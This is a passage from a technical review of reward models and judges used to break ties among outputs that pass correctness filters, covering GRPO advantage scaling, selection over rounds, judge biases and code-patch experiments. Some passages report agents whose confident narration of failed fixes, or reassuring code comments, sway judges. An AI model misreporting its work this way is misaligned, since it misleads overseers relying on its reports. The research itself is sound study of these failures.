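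| 95% | 66.3% | 33.7% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |

All-pass groups contribute nothing without a tie-breaker, but with one, each contributes as much total squared advantage as a mixed group. A model that passes 95% of the time therefore gets about two thirds of its training signal from the judge alone, even if the bonus is tiny.

Unanimous groups are common in training. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that the share of steps with no variation in reward rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. Both figures combine all-correct and all-wrong groups. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) tracked the two separately in *TRiMS* while training a model to reason more briefly. All-wrong groups made up more than half of the total at first and gradually declined, while all-correct groups persisted throughout.

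What happens in an all-wrong group depends on who can earn the bonus. If only passing outputs can, the advantages stay at zero. The rank bonus that Niu and colleagues use goes to failing outputs too, so under GRPO's rescaling an all-wrong group would train the model towards whichever wrong answer the judge prefers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses this problem for length penalties on wrong answers. The slope of the penalty cancels, and restricting the penalty to correct answers removes the signal. (The paper also concludes that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge. Within a single group it cannot, since no advantage can exceed $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. What grows is the advantage per token of difference.)

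A tie-breaker can also hide the change from the people running the training. Verma advises developers to log the share of groups with zero variance from the first step, as a warning sign. Once a judge adds a slightly different bonus to every output, that share falls to almost zero and the warning disappears. Developers have to log the variance of the filter's marks separately to see how much of the signal comes from the judge.

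The average reward may not show the change either. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that compare an output with others in its group, such as the share of comparisons it wins. These win rates always add up to the same total, so no change in the model can raise their average. GRPO still trains each output to beat the others, and even without the division it gives the win rate $K/(K-1)$ times its nominal weight in groups of $K$. The model's style could therefore keep moving towards the judge's preference while the average bonus stays flat.

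### When the differences are mostly noise

If the judge measured remaining quality accurately, giving its small differences full weight might be useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues examine what happens when it doesn't. They write each reward as true merit plus random noise, so that the variance within a group is roughly

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(\text{merit}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}).$$

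Dividing by $\sigma_r$ changes how much a group counts compared with other groups, but not the ratio of merit to noise within it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the outputs differ in merit by about 0.05 in one group but are equal in merit in another. Without the division, the first group's advantages would be about ten times as large as the second's. The division gives both groups equal weight, even though the model can learn only noise from the second.

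Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model. They used no correctness filter, so all the variation in reward came from the reward model, as it would in a unanimous group. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. The outputs also became a little more varied. Another language model judged the outputs on both benchmarks, so part of the gain could reflect preferences it shares with the reward model. In mathematics, where correctness was scored exactly, removing the division had little effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found only a small difference over 80 steps with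 a 1-billion-parameter model.

A developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the damage. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained models to forecast events and rewarded them for reporting accurate probabilities. With the division, the probabilities became too extreme and both measures of their quality steadily worsened, but the model's top choice was right about as often as before.

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a recommendation's reward was the share of people who had named the item. If one recommendation in a group matched an item that one person in 40 had named, it could get the same advantage as a match with an item that all 40 had named, a forty-fold amplification. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on list length, trained well, so this amplification is a worst case.

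As a control to separate a judge's information from its noise, Gwak and Ritter suggest calculating the bonuses as usual, then shuffling them at random among the outputs that share the winning answer. The rewards and advantages in each group keep the same spread, but the bonuses are no longer related to quality. If training with the shuffled bonuses produces an equally good model, the judge's preferences added nothing.

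### Changing the optimiser

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three algorithms by what they do with the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO skips the division, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Two other options are to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch or to rescale the filter's mark and the judge's score separately. The table shows the result of each method for output D from the earlier group of four, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.4 and, for separate scaling, a weight of 0.1 on the judge's score.

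| Method | D, bonuses up to 0.03 | D, bonuses up to 0.30 | Correct output when two of four pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.87 |
| Skip unanimous groups | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| No division | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Divide by the batch's deviation | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| Scale each reward separately | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

Skipping unanimous groups removes the problem most completely. Chang and colleagues chose DAPO for this reason, and Li, Lou and colleagues also filter out all-correct groups. But skipping wastes samples. At a 95% pass rate with groups of eight, a developer must sample about three times as many prompts to fill a batch. Skipping also prevents the model from learning from prompts it already gets right, which was one of the main reasons for adding a tie-breaker. Developers must use the filter's marks alone to decide which groups to skip, because the judge's bonuses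 make the variance of the total reward greater than zero even in unanimous groups.

Leaving out the division keeps the bonus as small as the developer intended, but also reduces the weight of hard prompts. If one output in 16 passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.75, while the undivided value is 0.94. The bonus may also regain weight late in training. Common optimisers such as AdamW divide each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients, so if mixed groups become rare, the optimiser can enlarge the judge's small signal.

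Bian and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch. This halved the largest advantage, from 3.75 to 1.88, and avoided a sharp fall in reward that occurred near step 280 with the ordinary version. They were dealing with rare correct outputs rather than a tie-breaking judge, but the same change would preserve most of the meaning of $\lambda$ as long as the batch contains enough failures. If every output in the batch passes, the bonuses are the only source of variation and $\lambda$ cancels again. However, in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, scaling by group worked better than scaling by batch for a 2-billion-parameter model.

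*GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward within the group before adding the rewards. *Decomposer* (2026) gives the full procedure, which multiplies the rescaled rewards by the developer's weights, adds them, and rescales the totals over the batch. The judge's weight then still has an effect in a unanimous group, at least while other groups in the batch are mixed. But rescaling still gives the judge's scores the same spread in every group, so noise among equally good outputs counts as much as a real difference in quality.

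### Rejection sampling over several rounds

Rejection sampling has no advantages to rescale, but repeating it can also turn a weak preference into a dominant one. Suppose 5% of a model's approved outputs have some trait, such as a closing summary, and a judge that always prefers the trait chooses from four approved outputs per prompt. By the limit on a single choice, the trait appears in $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, of the selected outputs. If the developer trains the model on these and repeats the process, the share after $t$ rounds is

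$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{4^t},$$

which gives 19%, 56% and 96%. Three rounds of choosing from four have the same effect as one choice from 64.

This calculation assumes that the trained model reproduces the selected outputs exactly and that each round samples from the newest model. It also assumes that every prompt has four independent approved outputs, and that the trait is equally common on all prompts and does not affect the chance of passing. A weaker preference slows the process. If the judge is only twice as likely to choose an output with the trait as one without it, the shares are 8%, 12% and 18%, and reaching 96% takes 12 rounds. If every round samples from the original model, the share never rises above its first-round level.

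A harmful trait can spread despite the filter. Suppose the trait halves an output's chance of passing, and the developer keeps sampling until four outputs pass. If the judge always prefers the trait, it still spreads to 10%, 19% and 36% of outputs after one, two and three rounds of training. If outputs without the trait pass 80% of the time, the model's overall pass rate falls from 78% to 66%, even though every training example passed the filter.

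Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a user picks one of $K$ outputs with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and the next model trains on the picks. If $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model can reach, each round satisfies

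$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The average therefore keeps rising until all outputs have the same reward. If the original model gives top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the process converges to a model that produces only those outputs, in their original proportions. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of $1/t$, so the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks with each round. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can learn any distribution. It applies to a tie-breaker if $r$ is the judge's score and every output under consideration has passed the filter. In that case, it shows that training produces more of what the judge rewards, whether or not users would want it.

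Mixing in other data limits the effect. If half of each round's training data is fresh material in which 5% of examples have the trait, the trait levels off at about 49% under the judge that always prefers it. If four fifths is fresh, it levels off at about 12%. In experiments with small images, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to counter deliberately misleading selection.

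The preference may also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users whose tastes drift towards what they are shown. Without fresh data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over completely, and which output does so depends on the starting point. With enough fresh data, the system settles into the same stable mix of outputs wherever it starts. Their bounds guarantee this only if selected outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data, and much less when the preference is strong. In practice, smaller amounts of fresh data may be enough. The same equations could describe a judge that developers keep retraining on the model's latest outputs.

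## Tests of judges on answers that are equally correct

The harm a tie-breaker can do depends partly on how strongly style affects its scores. Researchers measure this by giving judges equally correct answers and comparing the scores. The best-controlled tests use the same text with and without a single feature. Others compare different texts that reach the same verified answer, though these may also differ in clarity or detail. Many of the best-known measurements don't control for correctness, so judges may appear to prefer long answers partly because those answers are more often correct.

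### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a six-part benchmark for reward models. One part, Ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers each. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A judge's result depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the right answers.

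Suppose a judge gives "red" 6.0, "green" 5.2, "violet" 4.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The lowest-scored right answer is 3.5 above the wrong one, and the right answers differ by at most 1.5, so the judge gets full marks. But a correctness filter would remove "brown", and as a tie-breaker the judge would then choose "red" every time. If the three right answers formed a group in GRPO training, "red" would get an advantage of about +1 and "violet" about −1. A high Ties score therefore shows only that a judge's preferences among right answers are small compared with the gap between right and wrong answers, which no longer matters once the filter has removed the wrong ones.

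In 2025 the 25 leading judges scored between 60.6 and 88.3 on Ties. The best was a 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. A judge's overall score was a poor predictor of its Ties score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 75.4 across the benchmark but scored 67.2 on Ties, while GPT-4.1 averaged 72.3 and scored 85.4 on Ties. Training data also made a large difference. Among reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best one trained on one preference dataset scored 62.4, the best trained on another scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6.

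Judges have since improved on the benchmark as a whole. *R-Align* (2026) tested language-model judges, including GPT-5, and reports that most chose the preferred response around 90% of the time, though often for the wrong reasons. Very small reward models still do badly on Ties. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), ordinary reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored 5.5 and 6.1.

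Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 outputs. A model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its results, but its Ties score was less predictive, unsurprisingly, because most of the tasks measured whether the chosen answer was correct. Ties also doesn't test whether a judge can recognise differences in quality among correct answers. Answers such as "red" and "green" are equally good, so an ideal judge would give them the same score.

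### Length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem they took a correct solution and an incorrect one, both under 200 words on average, and had a language model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after padding.

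Length affected the choices of all five models, but not in the same direction. An older model did no better than chance at picking the correct solution from the ordinary pairs, but usually picked it once it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct solution less often once it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Developers who use a judge as a tie-breaker therefore can't assume it will favour long outputs, since a recent model may favour outputs that leave out useful explanation.

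This is a fairly strong control, because the padded solution was meant to reach the same answer. However, the model that did the padding had only 8 billion parameters, and any mistakes it introduced would justify part of the penalty. The test is also indirect, because the judges compared each correct solution with an incorrect one rather than with another correct one.

Larger datasets show a preference for length but don't control for correctness, so the longer responses may also have been more accurate or more complete. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 comparisons in which people chose between two chatbot responses. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In a different dataset, judged by GPT-4, the preferred responses averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239.

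### Lists, bold text and other formatting

Zhang and colleagues ran a much better-controlled test of formatting, published at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They collected responses that contained a feature such as bold text, removed the feature and asked judges to compare the two versions. Both versions had the same content, so neither was more correct than the other, whether or not the content was right. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge would score about 50%.

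| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 60% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 29% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 31% |

Each figure comes from 200 pairs, so a result within about seven points of 50% could be chance. All five judges strongly preferred bold text, but they disagreed about emojis and exclamation marks. OffsetBias was FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

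The last three judges are reward models that return a number, and they never gave both versions the same score. GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie, and did so for 19% of the pairs that differed in bold text and about half of those that differed in lists. (These counts imply a figure of 71% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists, not the 76% that the paper gives elsewhere.) A judge that can declare a tie can therefore avoid choosing on formatting alone, but it doesn't always do so.

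Formatting can also outweigh small differences in substance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two responses correctly calculated that a 60-metre building casts a shadow of about 148.5 metres when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the second response, which had slightly more rigorous notation. After the researchers put parts of the first response in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one. They picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

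Very little training data can bias a reward model towards a format. Zhang and colleagues started with about 72,000 comparisons, deleted those that contained the format under study and added some in which the formatted version always won. Adding 0.7% of such data raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, even 0.14%, or at most about 100 comparisons, raised it to 71.5%. The added comparisons were the only ones that contained the format, so nothing in the data contradicted them. A model trained on ordinary preference data, with examples on both sides, might be harder to bias.

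They then used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists for best-of-N selection. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are far smaller than in the worst case. If 42.8% of responses to every prompt had bold text, a judge that always preferred bold text would choose a response with it 99% of the time from only eight candidates. Some prompts probably produce bold text nearly always and others hardly ever, so the judge often has little choice of format. The experiment also had no correctness filter, and the shift could be larger among outputs that passed one.

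Training on the judge's preferences had a stronger effect. Over three rounds, each using fresh outputs from the latest model, the share of responses with bold text rose from 0.4% to 26.9%, and the share with lists from 27% to 55.6%. This experiment had no correctness filter either.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) gave code judges programs that behaved identically but looked different. Longer variable names, appeals to authority and comments asserting that the code was correct all made favourable verdicts more likely. Sometimes a judge that had recognised a program as faulty called it correct after such a change. A reassuring comment could therefore help a faulty program that passes the unit tests win the tie-break. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cautions that findings on code judges are often limited to one type of bias or one task.

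### Confident tone and answer order

Fein and colleagues changed only how certain each answer sounded, either stating it directly or beginning with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

Whether a preference for direct answers counts as a bias depends on which answers are being compared. Fein and colleagues accept that a direct correct answer may deserve a higher score than a hedged one, so by their standard the preference is legitimate among outputs that are all correct. The risk is that a confident wrong answer passes the correctness check and then beats an answer that admits doubt. Directness can also mislead when the model guessed the right answer.

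Language model judges that compare several answers also often favour one position, such as the first. Reward models usually score one response at a time, so the order of the candidates can't affect their scores. But Fein and colleagues found that the position of an answer within the text could affect the score, in both multiple-choice and free-form settings.

A preference for the first candidate is less dangerous than a preference for a style feature. If the system shuffles the candidates, a judge that always picks the first is picking at random, which wastes any skill it has but doesn't select for any trait. Without shuffling, the judge can favour whatever the system lists first, such as the shortest output, because it finished soonest.

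### Preference for a model's own text

A model may rate its own text highly because the text is good. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten judges gave their own outputs with the scores they gave other models' outputs. On average, GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These differences aren't adjusted for quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared when the study added controls.

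*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, found that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than a panel of other judges ranked the same answers. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The effect remained after the study accounted for the order of presentation and for how generously each judge scored. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect slightly. Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for quality without needing to know which answers are correct, since the panel should also rank a good answer highly. However, it assumes that the panel has no shared bias against the author's style.

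Malik and colleagues used similar reasoning to study reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. They had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from the model they were built on, or from its relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Training data didn't explain the whole effect.

If one model wrote all the approved outputs, a judge's uniform preference for that model's text adds the same amount to every score and cannot change the ranking. The preference can affect the ranking when the candidates come from several models, or when some are closer than others to the style the judge favours.

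### Separating bias from legitimate preference

A longer correct answer may explain more, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. A judge that prefers such an answer may be recognising remaining quality. For self-preference, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two with a formula:

$$\text{Bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m).$$

Here $a$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, $m$ is how often it chooses its own answer in those cases, and $u$ is how often it does so when its answer is worse. The first term is the share of all comparisons in which the judge wrongly chooses its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. Suppose a judge's answers are better 80% of the time, and it chooses them in 90% of those cases and in 40% of the rest. Both terms are 0.08, so the overall bias is zero, even though the judge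 chooses its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer is worse.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) applied a similar distinction to tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own outputs more, mostly because those outputs were more often correct. To work on outputs that have already passed a correctness check, this method, like HedgeTune, would need labels for something other than correctness.

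The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval uses statistical adjustment to estimate how often a model would win if both responses were equally long. If longer responses win because they explain more, this kind of adjustment removes credit for the explanation as well as for the padding. Editing a single feature avoids this problem when the edit leaves the content unchanged. Removing bold formatting barely affects the content, but breaking up a list may make the response harder to read.

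In the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the responses people preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected. For GPT-4 the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%, though it judged a different set of responses. People may like bold text because it helps them or because it makes a response look more careful than it is, so their preferences don't settle whether judges are right to favor it.

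Whether extra length is justified also depends on the question, which some reward models barely use. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that having a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model choose among 16 solutions to each mathematics problem raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the question was hidden from the reward model, accuracy was still 66.1%. Some of the solutions were wrong, so the test doesn't isolate preferences among correct answers. But a score based mainly on a solution's internal coherence can hardly reflect how long an answer the user needed.

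### Repairs to the judge

ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model produces two scores, and training pushes one to track length and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer then discards the length score. Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to formatting. The sum of the two scores has to predict which response won, and training also minimises

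$$|\rho(r_A, n)| - \rho(r_D, n),$$

where $n$ counts a feature such as bold words, $r_A$ is the quality score, $r_D$ is the format score and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of examples. Bold text was rare in the training data, so many batches gave unstable correlations. Grouping the examples that contained it largely solved this.

After the repair, the model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%. Its accuracy on an earlier version of RewardBench changed little, except on reasoning, where it rose from 85.1% to 89.7%. Deleting every training comparison that contained either format also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data and produced a less accurate model.

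Fein and colleagues correct a reward model's biases after training. They find the direction in its internal activations that separates, for example, padded correct answers from concise ones, and subtract the part of each activation that lies along it. This reduced the biases for length, confident tone and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked less well on the preference for particular models' writing styles, which no single direction captured.

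Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward model and a penalty for length. Its responses became shorter but more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a repair to a judge succeeded or moved the problem elsewhere, because selection and training produce different responses from those in the test. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone. They recommend using the repaired judge for best-of-N or training, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting outputs.

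Another approach is to stop teaching the judge arbitrary preferences. In the standard training method, the difference between two scores represents the odds that people prefer one response to the other, so two equally good responses should get equal scores. But the data usually record only a winner, even when the choice was nearly arbitrary. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among annotators to indicate how strong each preference is. This raised the overall RewardBench 2 score by 3 points, and Ties was among the parts that improved most.

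Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, train a small judge for mathematics that reads the internal activations of the model that wrote the solution. If $P$ is the set of correct solutions to a problem, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $s$ the judge's score, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{|P||W|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in W}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right).$$

Each term in Li and Zhu's loss compares a correct solution with a wrong one, so the loss doesn't train the judge to rank one correct solution above another. They compared it with ListMLE, a loss that requires a complete ranking, and with a loss that scores each solution separately. When the judge chose among eight solutions to grade-school problems, accuracy was 85.9% with their loss, 84.6% with ListMLE and 83.9% with separate scoring. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the three accuracies were within half a point of each other, less than the variation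 between training runs.

HSRM's training doesn't teach an arbitrary order among correct solutions, but it doesn't make their scores equal either. The loss has the strongest effect on the correct solutions with the lowest scores, which tends to narrow the spread without necessarily eliminating it. Problems with only correct solutions contribute nothing to training. At inference time the system still returns the highest-scoring solution, and Li and Zhu measured only whether that solution was correct.

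## Experiments on choosing among outputs that pass the tests

A tie-breaker can help, make no difference or do harm, depending on what the judge responds to. To find out which happens, an experiment needs a filter, a judge and a control that picks at random from the outputs that passed the filter. Few experiments have all three. Most of the evidence comes from code, where running tests is an easy way to filter outputs. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes filter-then-rank as common in systems that repair software. After tests remove some patches, these systems usually choose among the rest by majority vote or with an AI judge.

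### A judge against a random draw

In *S**, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison with all three parts on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. A model wrote eight programs for each problem and revised them using their results on the problem's public tests. Four methods then chose among the programs that passed. The first picked one at random. The second counted how many extra tests, written by GPT-4o mini, each program passed. In the third, a judge compared the programs in pairs. In the fourth, a model was asked for an input on which two programs would behave differently, and the judge was shown the results of running both programs on it. The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen program was correct.

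| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| Extra tests | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Judge | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| Judge shown test runs | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 57.5% |

(Each column is for the model that wrote the programs, and the averages come from the four models' results. The paper gives an average of 53.1% for extra tests and concludes that they didn't help, but that figure doesn't match its own results for the four models.)

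The judge beat the random draw by 1.9 points on average. The gain ranged from zero for the smallest model to 4.3 points for QwQ. Li, Cao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so chance could explain the smaller differences. Showing the judge the test runs roughly doubled the average gain. A judge that only reads two programs has to predict what they will do, and it often predicts incorrectly.

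The judge here found false positives, meaning wrong programs that had passed the public tests. There are usually few public tests. In CodeContests, another benchmark in the same paper, problems average two public tests and 202 private ones. Many wrong programs can therefore pass the filter, and the judge can still tell candidates apart by correctness. The experiment doesn't show how well it would choose among programs that all work.

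### R2E-Gym

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, used a judge to choose among patches with equal test results. They had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues. At least one of the 26 attempts was right for 64.4% of the issues, so no selection method could do better.

They scored the patches in two ways. The first used tests, both the project's existing ones, which show whether a patch has broken anything, and new ones that a second model wrote for the issue. A patch got zero unless it did as well as any other candidate on the existing tests. Otherwise it got a point for each new test it passed. The second scorer was a judge with 14 billion parameters. It read the issue, the full record of the agent's work and the patch, then answered YES or NO to whether the patch was correct. Its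 score was

$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The combined method adds the two scores. Tests count in whole points and the judge can contribute at most one, so the judge in effect decides only between patches that passed the same number of tests.

| Method of selection | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
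| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Tests, with the judge breaking ties | 49.8% |
| The same, after the judge discards all but its top n patches | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Breaking ties with the judge solved about 30 more issues out of 500 than using the tests alone, assuming the tests-alone method broke its ties arbitrarily. This is the best result for a tie-breaking judge in these experiments, even though the judge was no better than the tests on its own. The two scorers made different mistakes. The tests often couldn't distinguish between patches, while the judge could always rank them but sometimes did so for poor reasons.

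The filter in R2E-Gym keeps the patches that score best on the tests, even if they don't pass every one. Jain and colleagues also tried a version closer to ordinary filter-then-rank, which combined the judge with only the existing tests and solved 47.4% of issues. Adding the new tests raised this to 51.0%, while adding tests from an older system instead raised it to only 48.8%. Running the test-writing model more times also helped more than adding candidates. Going from 16 attempts per issue to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, whereas five more runs of the test-writing model raised it to 49.3%.

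In the 51.0% version, the judge does more than break ties. It first keeps only the n patches it ranks highest, and only those are then compared on the tests, so a patch that passes every test can lose because the judge ranked it too low. Jain and colleagues also apply the existing tests after this step, and a patch only has to match the best result among those the judge kept. If the judge has discarded every patch that leaves existing features intact, one that breaks them can win. The gain was 1.2 points, or about six issues, which could easily be chance. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* also uses the judge first, but the verifier makes the final decision.

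### How much the agent's narration counts

Jain and colleagues trained another judge that saw only the final patch. Using it alone to choose among attempts solved 37.6% of issues, compared with 42.8% for the first judge. The patch alone determines whether an issue is fixed, so they conclude that the first judge relies heavily on other things, such as the agent's own account of its work. In one wrong attempt that the first judge had accepted, it attended most to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and the edge cases were handled.

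Most of the drop may simply reflect the loss of useful evidence. A third judge, which saw the patch and the record of the agent's work but not the agent's written thoughts, solved 41.4%. Removing the thoughts therefore lowered the result by 1.4 points, and removing the rest of the record lowered it by another 3.8. The rest of the record includes the commands the agent ran and their output, which can be good evidence that a patch works. This split is rough because the thoughts and command output often repeat each other. The attention result is also weak evidence, since a passage can get a lot of attention without changing the verdict.

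Even so, an agent can write a confident account of a failed repair, and a judge that reads the account may believe it. These figures are for the judge working alone, so they don't show how often the agent's account decides between patches with equal test results. The account could matter more in those cases, because the tests have already removed some of the plainly wrong patches.

### Why patches tie

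For most of the issues Jain and colleagues examined, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. Many of the ties were therefore between a patch that fixed the issue and one that didn't.

A test counts as separating right patches from wrong ones only if at least one right patch passes and every wrong patch fails, or the reverse. A test that catches nine wrong patches out of ten doesn't count. This strict measure suits the purpose, because a single wrong patch that passes every test ties with the right one.

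Many of the tests were faulty. Some never reproduced the bug, and others contained errors that made the correct fix fail. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning that some wrong patch passed them and every right patch failed. A toxic test can put a wrong patch ahead by a whole point, and a judge that only breaks ties cannot reverse that lead. Jain and colleagues think this is why letting the judge discard patches first helped a little.

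Developers can reduce the number of apparent ties by improving the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests by whether they distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, as well as whether they reproduce the bug. Models that learned from examples chosen on this basis wrote better tests than models that learned from the same amount of data chosen for reproducing bugs, but the study did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

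### False positives in short programs

How many wrong programs pass depends on the model as well as the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, filtered them with the original unit tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For some weak models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling would have let them match GPT-4o's accuracy.

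Extra attempts soon stopped helping, as the paper's mathematical model predicts. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

Stroebl and his co-authors read ten of the false positives. One program was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained no decimals. Others mishandled an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. A judge that reads code carefully could catch faults like these.

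The false positives also broke naming conventions and guidelines on comments and length more often than the correct programs did, whichever model wrote them. This suggests that a judge that favors tidy code might avoid false positives without detecting any bugs. But the false positives came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and a model may write untidy code for those tasks whether or not the code is correct. A tie-breaker compares programs for the same task, where tidiness may be a much weaker sign of correctness.

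### What reviewers find in patches that pass

Hidden tests can expose false positives, but only a reader can assess most other aspects of quality. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

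Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other flaws such as verbose or brittle code, and one didn't correctly implement the core of the task. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The original human versions had taken 1.3 hours.

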